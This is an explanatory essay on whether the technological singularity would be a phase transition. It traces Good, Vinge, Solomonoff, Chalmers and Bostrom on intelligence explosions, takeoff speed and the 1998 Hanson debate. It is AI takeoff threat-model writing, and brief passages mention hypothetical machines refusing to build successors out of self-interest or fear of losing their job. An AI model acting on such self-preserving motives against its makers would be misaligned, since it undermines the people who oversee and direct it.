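# The technological singularity as a phase transition in AI, and the conditions it would need

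## What is the technological singularity, and what would make it a phase transition?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress so fast that human affairs change fundamentally. Most versions of the idea give the main role to artificial intelligence (AI). One more specific version holds that AI improves gradually until it passes some threshold, after which progress follows a different pattern and quickly produces machines far more capable than people. On that view, the singularity would resemble a phase transition, an abrupt physical change such as the boiling of water. How well the comparison holds depends on what has to reach the threshold, and writers have had several different things in mind.

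### The history of the word

This use of "singularity" goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gives the conversation one sentence in a long memoir, without mentioning intelligent machines or making clear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Taken literally, the term fits a loss of predictability better than runaway growth, though a remark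 in conversation may not have been meant that precisely.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the singularity to machine intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes this line, whose image now came from physics, in its entry for "singularity". As a novelist, Vinge complained that nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future if minds beyond human understanding arrived first.

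Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb. He saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, and for the mechanism he quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

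Vinge uses many images of thresholds in his 1993 paper. He compares the approach of the Singularity to the shock wave in a gas accelerating through a critical speed, imagines researchers protesting that their earlier models were inert and that they were only adjusting some parameters, and mentions avalanches. These images convey suddenness, but he does not say which quantity would reach a critical value or what that value would be. The closest he comes to a measurable quantity is computer hardware as powerful as a human brain, which he thinks AI would probably need first, with much difficult software still to write afterwards.

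### Three claims under one name

The word soon took on too many meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine in the literature, some of them incompatible. In one, the singularity is a runaway process, while in another it is the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to level off. Sandberg noted that Vinge's own essay used several of these meanings at once.

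A debate in 1998 had produced a shorter list. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people were treating three separate claims as one. The first, which he called Verticality, was that progress becomes so fast that its graph is nearly a vertical line. The second was superintelligence, which Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ: superintelligence*, defined as an intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". The third was unpredictability, the claim that nobody can know before the event what the world will be like after it. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Superintelligence might arrive quickly and yet leave a world that was fairly easy to foresee. Bostrom thought that whether to call this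 a singularity was a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

In his reply, Vinge called verticality "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence", a view he based mostly on analogy with the past. Hanson (1998) quotes the reply in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* and asks for an analysis that would support so fast a transition. Vinge had allowed that a slower one was possible, but Hanson objects that this admission doesn't replace the analysis. Even on Vinge's own account, then, a person can accept what he regarded as the core of the idea and still doubt that anything sudden will happen.

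The question of a threshold concerns only the first two claims, near-vertical progress and superintelligence, which are about what machines and economies would do. Unpredictability is about what observers could know, and an abrupt change need not be unpredictable. Physicists, for example, can say in advance at what temperature water will boil. In *Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 mailing-list message, Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for the enormously accelerated change and calling the limit of foresight "the horizon". The proposal did not catch on. According to AISafety.info, a project that publishes introductions to AI safety, people who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) now seldom use the word "singularity" and talk instead of an intelligence explosion or "takeoff".

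### Boiling water, and the speed of takeoff

Water heated from 20°C at sea level mainly gets hotter until it reaches 100°C. More heat then turns the liquid into steam instead of raising its temperature, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times the space. A phase transition is an abrupt change of this kind in how a system behaves when some quantity, here temperature, passes a critical value. The comparison with the singularity is appealing because trends measured before a phase transition can fail after it. For example, a curve could closely fit measurements of water between 20°C and 90°C but give the wrong prediction for 120°C.

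A phase transition can have a sharp threshold and still happen slowly, a point that writers on the singularity tend to overlook. The change in the pan is abrupt with respect to temperature, but it takes time. Bringing the water to the boil takes about 335 kilojoules of heat and boiling it all away takes about 2,260, so on a steady flame the transition lasts nearly seven times as long as the warming before it.

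In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in hours to months, while in a soft takeoff this takes years to decades. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a hard takeoff as starting so abruptly that it would look more like a natural disaster than a social or technical change, perhaps as the side effect of some innocent experiment. A fast takeoff need not involve a jump, though many people assume it must. AISafety.info distinguishes fast takeoff from discontinuous takeoff, and cites forecasts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AI progress stays continuous throughout and still becomes extremely fast at the end. AI might also cross a real threshold whose consequences take thirty years to unfold, because factories and laboratories take time to build.

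Sandberg's list of nine meanings includes "phase transition", but he uses the term more loosely than physicists do. He means a shift to new forms of organisation, such as artificial minds replacing humanity or a new level of control appearing above existing ones, as when single cells came together into bodies. He concedes that this model is largely qualitative, and that the transition is undefined without a detailed account of the parts. This is a serious defect for anyone trying to predict whether such a transition is coming. A testable version has to name a quantity, its critical value and the behaviour on either side of that value, and there are at least three candidates.

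### Three kinds of threshold

The oldest candidate is a feedback threshold. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. If the first round improves a system by 10 points on some scale and each later round yields half as much as the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each round instead yields 1.2 times as much as the last, the gains run 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the tenth round alone adds about 52. The critical value of this ratio is 1, where each round is just enough to sustain the next, as in the chain reaction of a nuclear reactor.

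People have marked this threshold in different places. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, put the start of the loop at the point where an AI becomes better at designing AI than the team of programmers who built it. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom later used the term "crossover" for the stage at which most further improvement comes from the AI itself. Neither point is quite the threshold in the arithmetic, because an AI could outdo its makers, do nearly all the remaining work and still find that each round of improvement yields half as much as the last. Salamon allows for this by writing that a feedback loop "may" ensue.

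At a capability threshold, by contrast, the critical quantity might be the size of a system or the breadth of its training, and a new and much more powerful kind of performance appears past the critical value. The usual precedent is the human mind, whose abilities evolved for other purposes but turned out to work for physics and software engineering. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, called it a "sharp left turn" when an AI system's abilities quickly generalise across many fields in the same way.

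The third candidate is a lasting change in the growth of the world economy, from output doubling every few decades to doubling every few years or faster. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that history on the largest scale looks like a series of distinct growth modes, each much faster than the one before. He notes that some people take this to suggest another is coming, but he puts little weight on the observation. The trigger is less clear than in the other two cases. One possibility is machines becoming able to replace human workers in nearly every job.

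These thresholds are logically independent, and some people expect one without another. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but does not expect a sudden leap in ability to start it. On such a view, AI systems get steadily better at research, the yield of each round rises slowly from 0.9 to 1.1, and no test of ability shows a jump when the yield passes 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement begins, in which case AI would cross a capability threshold without first crossing a feedback threshold.

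Rapid economic growth need not coincide with superintelligence or self-improving AI. If AI systems became as good as a competent office worker and never got any better, they would not be superintelligent or capable of improving themselves, but anyone with enough computers could copy them by the million. Sandberg concludes from his survey of growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" can be copied, as it could be in this case. Alternatively, the AI at a single company could pass the feedback threshold and improve itself for months while power stations were built and drug trials run at their old pace. Sandberg makes the same distinction between a local singularity, which happens to one system or a small group, and a global one.

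Steady progress with no threshold can even look like a phase transition. Sandberg calls this model "linear takeover" and takes the idea from Yudkowsky. If all human adults fell between 95 and 105 on some scale of intelligence, and machines started at 0 and gained 5 points every year, every machine would look stupid for nineteen years, because people are poor at telling one sub-human level from another. In the next two years, machines would pass everybody. Observers would report a sudden leap, though machines had kept improving at the same rate. Reports of surprise are therefore weak evidence for a threshold of any kind.

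### Four shapes of growth

Much of the argument over takeoff is about the shape of a curve, and people use "exponential" for several very different shapes. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. Singular growth is the extreme form of super-exponential growth, in which the curve passes every finite level before a fixed date, provided the equation holds that long. In the table below, all four curves start at 100 and reach 200 in year 10.

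| Shape of growth | Start | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 10 a year) | 100 | 200 | 250 | 290 | 300 | 400 |
| Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | 100 | 200 | 283 | 373 | 400 | 800 |
| Super-exponential (one doubling in the first decade, two in the second, three in the third) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 696 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Singular (each doubling takes half as long as the last) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | no value | no value |

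The last two rows have the same values at the start, in year 10 and in year 15, so someone with only those readings could not tell which kind of growth was under way. By year 20, one is at 800 and the other has no value. Exponential growth has no threshold. It looks explosive on a long enough chart, but its percentage rate is the same in year 30 as in year 1, and changing the chart's scale moves the apparent "knee" of the curve to a different date.

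The "no value" in year 20 is a singularity in the mathematical sense. It is a property of the equation, and hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of the term but remarks that few, if any, find it plausible. His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Limited resources alone would rule out infinite progress. Even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that.

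Some economists have concluded that an equation with a singularity must be a bad description of growth, and have chosen equations without one. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because a model can fit present and near-future growth well and break down only later, when factors it leaves out begin to matter. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who see such singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much as a critical point does in physics. The curve can therefore be used as a warning that the present pattern of growth cannot last, but it doesn't show what will replace that pattern. World population roughly followed such a curve for a long time, then left it in the 1970s for a regime of slower growth.

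## What would have to happen first?

To work out what machines would have to do for progress to become explosive, we need an account of how AI would improve AI, which a curve fitted to past growth doesn't provide. Most accounts start from a few sentences in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

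### Good's inference, step by step

A machine that beats every person at every intellectual task would, by definition, beat every person at designing machines, since that is an intellectual task. But an intelligence explosion needs a machine that can design something better than itself, and being better than people at design doesn't guarantee that.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the missing step by arguing that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. People would have designed the first machine, so it would be within the range of what people can design. Because the machine would be a better designer than people, it could design something beyond that range, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, which the first would have designed, and to every machine after it.

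This reasoning gives a sequence in which each machine is better than the last, but it doesn't establish how much better. The gains could halve with every round, and so never get past a ceiling, and the reasoning would still hold. Good therefore uses "unquestionably" for something his inference leaves open. The inference also doesn't establish how quickly the machines would improve, since each one might need a century to design the next.

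The comparison with "any man" is also a problem because nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine could be better than any single engineer but worse than a company with ten thousand of them. Adding it to the company would then help a little without starting an intelligence explosion. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom avoid this problem by comparing the AI with the whole team that programmed it.

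Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no argument for this figure, but if the step beyond human level cost a thousand times as much as the step up to it, machines might stay at human level for a long time. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good thought that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by gradually acquiring new equipment.

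### What the first machine would need

Good devotes only a few lines to the intelligence explosion. Most of his paper is about how to build the machine. He thought this would take highly parallel hardware, some understanding of meaning and memory, and a lot of money.

Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does, but the brain does far more things at once. The machine would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. Good suggested linking the units by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of each connection.

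He worried less about storing information than about finding the right piece of it. Nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, he wrote, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. He thought the brain finds the right statement partly by storing meanings instead of wordings, which reduces the number of links it needs. In his example, any proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, so a machine that stored wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two propositions, while a machine that stored meanings would need only one. To explain how neurons could store meanings, he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that become active together.

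The builders would not have to work all this out in advance, however. Good expected that a large artificial neural network with well-chosen settings would learn meaning from rewards and corrections, much as a child does. That guess has held up better than his suggestion of radio transmitters. The systems that now handle language best are large neural networks that learned it from examples.

Good estimated that simulating every neuron would cost $100 billion, or ten dollars per neuron. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million "keyneses", a unit based on someone's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world. But he doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, before the machine existed. He hoped that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract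 large grants.

He thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. In a 1959 report, he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, according to Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation. Both forecasts were wrong, but they do not count against his inference, which is about what would happen once the machine existed.

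### Solomonoff's milestones

Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, put the steps in order. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists seven milestones, six of which were still in the future when he wrote.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth that began modern AI research | Already past |
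| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the forming of new concepts | 1 to 50 years from 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields its makers chose | A few years after C and D |
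| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F, in his worked example |

Adding up his likelier figures puts the last milestone between the mid-2010s and the mid-2040s. He also estimated F separately, from the price of hardware. If the computing power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and the price halved every four years, the computing power of ten thousand brains would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025.

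Good's loop begins with a machine far more intelligent than any human, whereas Solomonoff has machines working on their own improvement before they reach human level. He didn't expect this alone to set off a runaway. Progress speeds up at F, when there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. With twice the researchers, he reasoned, the price of computing would halve every two years instead of every four, and it would fall faster still as the artificial community grew. This requires many machines, but none of them has to be cleverer than a person. Training the first one is expensive, but copying its memory into the next costs very little.

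Solomonoff called B the most critical bottleneck. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field) was drawing good students away. Attempts at C had not gone well either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for improving itself. Machines have since learned to read English without a general theory of problem solving, so the milestones need not come in this order.

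The plan also relied on computing getting cheaper for decades. Solomonoff knew that past price drops had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". In an afterthought he wrote that his price estimate for a brain's worth of hardware might be 3 to 10 times too low. But he now thought F would need much less hardware than he had supposed, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than human colleagues can by talking.

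### Routes, hardware and software

In 1993, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, only one of which was AI. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He supposed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

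Amplification doesn't fit a sudden transition well, though, because a person who gets slightly better tools each year has no obvious moment of becoming superhuman. Chalmers adds that biological brains are probably limited in speed and perhaps by their architecture, so he expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

Apart from biology, all of Vinge's routes depend largely on better hardware, and he based his window of 2005 to 2030 mostly on the hardware trend. He reports that participants at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992 disagreed about how much hardware would be enough. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority accepted an estimate from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and expected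 hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does much more computing than people usually assume, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been short by a factor of ten billion.

If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap takes 20 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes about 66. Parity would then come around 2012 on the first minority's view and around 2058 on the second's. Solomonoff had assumed that ten million dollars would buy a brain's worth of hardware in 1985. The earliest and latest of these dates are more than seventy years apart, and most of the disagreement is about how much computing power a brain has, which faster computers do nothing to settle.

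Even with enough hardware, researchers would still have to write the software. Chalmers considered software the biggest obstacle and thought in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends. Vinge also expected machines to reach human level only once hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

A delay caused by a hard software problem would also make the transition more abrupt. Salamon and Bostrom point out that if software comes last, there may already be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed. Its owners could also copy it until it filled the available computers, and could edit and test new versions much faster than anyone can raise and educate a child.

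However, speed may not be enough. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", which is a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a higher kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. A fast human-level mind could do research, as people do, so it might find a better design, but showing this would take evidence other than hardware figures.

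### What failure would look like

Vinge also described the signs that would show his prediction was failing. In 1993 he wrote that if the pessimists about neurons were right, or the philosophers who deny that machines can think, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chips would have become too complicated for people to design and nobody would have automated the work. There would be some very powerful computers, but nothing in them would ever "wake up". He thought this would probably seem like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

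Fourteen years later, in the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) gave a different account, in which software failures prevent the singularity. Large projects to exploit the new hardware fail more and more spectacularly until they have to be abandoned. Customers stop asking for better chips because they can't use the ones they have, and manufacturers slow down even though they haven't reached a physical limit. Materials research then stagnates, partly for lack of new computers. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around asking where the Singularity was. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

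In both versions, hardware stops improving because software has failed to keep up, whereas the singularity forecasts were based on the hardware trend continuing by itself. The feedback loop between AI and its tools can slow progress as well as speed it up.

### From human level to far beyond

Chalmers split Good's inference into separate claims so that critics would have to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", by which he means anything that keeps intelligent systems from using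 their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Both arguments support the possibility of AI much better than they support a date. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

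The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, making the copy more exact doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. A critic could reply that human intelligence is at a limit, either of what is possible or of what we can create. Chalmers finds this implausible but cannot rule it out.

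The third premise, from AI+ to AI++, addresses how large each step is, which Good had left open. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

He also shows how to avoid the word "intelligence", which some researchers doubt refers to a single thing. G can be any capacity that varies between systems, such as programming ability. G(x) is the amount of it that system x has, and G′(x) is the highest G of any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, we can create a system with more G than we have. Second, among the systems that follow, if one has more G than another by some factor, its G′ is larger by at least the same factor.

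Let δ be the ratio of the first machine's G to the human level. That machine can create a system with at least δ times its own G, and the new system can do the same, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1 and each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

Suppose the thesis fails, and a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The series would never get more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he suspects that the gains would grow instead. His evidence is that small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs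 nothing of importance. This shows that differences in ability can have disproportionate effects, but one exceptional person is weak evidence about whether those effects are large enough to produce the next increase in ability.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. A critic can almost always make it fail by changing the scale, for example to a logarithmic one, so Chalmers restricts it to measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence. Another difficulty is that the self-amplifying capacity may not be one that anybody cares about. Machines could become ever better at programming without improving much at medicine or diplomacy, unless these abilities tend to rise together. Chalmers expects enough abilities to do so for an explosion to be interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

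These gains could still come slowly. If every generation took two years, those 49 generations would last 98 years. But if each new machine also thinks twice as fast as the one that designed it, the second generation needs one year, the third needs six months, and all 49 produce the same gains in just under four years. Chalmers bases his "soon after" on this speedup, assuming that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. He accepts that physical limits would eventually end the process, but doubts that human thought is anywhere near them.

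### Effort and resistance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the process as continuous instead of dividing it into generations. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. As *Superintelligence 6* notes, the equation is true by definition. It can't predict anything until someone specifies how the two quantities will change, and because Bostrom gives intelligence no unit, nobody can simply measure them. The equation still helps distinguish cases. If the effort comes from the AI and rises in proportion to its intelligence, while recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two increases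 cancel out and growth is only linear, even if the AI supplies all the effort.

Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort that goes into improving an AI system, to rise twice. Human-level AI would first attract money and researchers. Once the system passed the crossover, the point where it does most of its own improving, the effort would grow as the system became more capable.

He is less sure about recalcitrance. It is high for human organisations, since people put enormous effort into running them better and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. It might be low for AI, especially if one last key insight arrived when everything else was ready. A project could also buy far more hardware, or have its new system read the whole internet. He concludes that going from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he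 cannot exclude decades.

The reading guide gives a reason to doubt this. The easy gains would be large if a human-level AI appeared out of nowhere, but its makers would probably have used them up while developing it. For example, a machine that can read at great speed would probably have read most of the internet already. Language models have since borne this out, as they became capable by reading vast amounts of text.

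The guide also considers how a project reaches the crossover, using Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. To get near the crossover, Google would have to improve almost everything its employees do. An AI that could do most kinds of research would be much better placed to reach the crossover than a search engine, but the example shows that a system can be useful to its makers and still be far from driving its own progress.

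More effort does not reliably bring faster progress either. The guide compares funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980 and later changed again, with several measures of how the technology improved, and finds surprisingly little relationship. This was a quick look at one field, chosen as an example, so it is weak evidence about AI. Still, it suggests that the rise in interest Bostrom expects when AI reaches human level might speed up progress less than he supposes.

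### Running out, or deciding to stop

Even if the gains are large enough, something outside the loop may hold it back. Chalmers calls such obstacles situational defeaters, and they include wars, accidents and shortages. He observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of some resource, such as energy. He thinks the energy supply will last for many generations of AI+, and that the machines will find ways to get more. His argument covers the total supply but not how quickly it can grow, so a research loop that takes weeks could still be delayed for years while power stations are built.

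Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or might actively prevent others from building it. The machines might also refuse to create their successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they see that better machines would not be in their interests. A single AI+ that strongly valued making better AI could be enough to overcome these obstacles, but Chalmers thinks this is true only if it comes first, because otherwise other AI+ systems might be there to control it.

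Vinge did not think that a decision to stop could last. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed, in a discussion with Chalmers, that the United States would not block AI+ for fear that a foreign power would build it. This is a good reason to doubt that one country would stop alone. It is less convincing against an agreement that all the leading countries could check and enforce, since fear of a rival would then be a reason to agree.

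### The six conditions

These writers were not all describing the same process, but between them they name six conditions for a fast transition driven by self-improving AI.

1. AI systems can do AI research. They have to match the teams that do it now, either by being better than the people in those teams or by being far more numerous. Until then, human researchers set the pace.

2. The method that produces these systems can be extended. If it can't, the world may gain millions of artificial researchers, but none much better than the human ones.

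3. Gains pay for the next gains. Each round has to improve the system's ability to do research by enough to make the next round at least as productive. This is the feedback threshold.

4. The rounds get shorter. Without this there can still be an intelligence explosion, but it may take a century.

5. No bottleneck binds. Chips, energy, money and slow experiments have to keep up with the research, or the slowest of them will decide how fast the whole process goes.

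6. Nobody decides to stop, or those who do cannot make the decision hold. This applies to governments and companies, and eventually to the AI systems themselves.

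## What did the singularity community of 1998 say for and against a sudden jump?

Two of these conditions, that each gain is enough to produce the next and that the rounds get shorter, were already in dispute in 1998, when Hanson collected thirteen comments on Vinge's idea. Hanson (1998) says in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he asked each person for up to 1,500 words and invited anyone interested to a two-week debate afterwards. The debate was held on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Most participants thought machines would eventually surpass people, and argued about how suddenly it would happen.

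Hanson had also invited comments from Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology (here meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule), but none of them sent one. The commenters included the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen, and Bostrom and Sandberg. The main critics of a sudden jump were Max More and Hanson, who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and argued as an economist. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls More one of the earliest pioneers of transhumanist thinking. The main advocate was Yudkowsky, who described his background as computer programming with some cognitive science.

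On 17 September, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth". Yudkowsky replied that the important word was "there", and named Moravec and Drexler as allies elsewhere.

### Vinge's case for speed

Vinge argued from the history of adaptation. Natural selection can test a design only as fast as animals live and die. People can try things out in their heads, which made adaptation several orders of magnitude faster. Computers can now run some simulations faster than brains, and Vinge thought it plausible that the next speedup would look like a sudden jump by human standards.

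Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that it had not accelerated much over the past century even though computers had become vastly faster.

Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that computers had been too weak to matter, in a selection of posts from the debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He expected total computing power to overtake total human brainpower within a few decades. If machines could use their computing power as well as people use their brains, the world's capacity to solve problems would then grow with the hardware, first a thousandfold and later a millionfold. This threshold requires no feedback, because steadily growing computing power overtakes constant human brainpower.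 Hanson replied that hardware growing at its existing pace would mean a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. Doubling every two years would still be extraordinary for an economy, since it means growth of about 41% a year.

In a post of 16 September, Vinge gave odds on the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to do so. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" among large numbers of small linked computers as the most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. The amplification of human intelligence and a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a global organism tied for third. Hanson, who had hoped to focus the debate on Vinge's analysis, then gave up, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was not willing to elaborate or defend them.

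Vinge was more specific about how the singularity might fail. In his replies to the commentators he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of what the hardware can do. Moore's law is the observation that chips improve exponentially, so under the Counterpoint what computers achieve would improve only linearly. If hardware improved a thousandfold in twenty years, for example, software would gain three equal steps, one for each factor of ten. Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and admitted that he had no measure of software's effectiveness. He suggested watching how people build large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept engineering them line by line, but thought the singularity more likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods. In that case, the most powerful systems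 might be best described in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, have since taken over much of AI. That favours the singularity by Vinge's test, though the test concerns whether software can keep improving and has little to do with how fast.

He told More that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be "ever so much safer". He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win.

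### Recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky had made a more exact argument two years earlier, in a mailing-list post that Hanson answered in November 1996. He reasoned that computing power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the computers experience them. In his essay "Staring into the Singularity", a group of human-equivalent computers takes two years to double computer speeds, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. This is the singular curve from the earlier table, with a mechanism to explain it.

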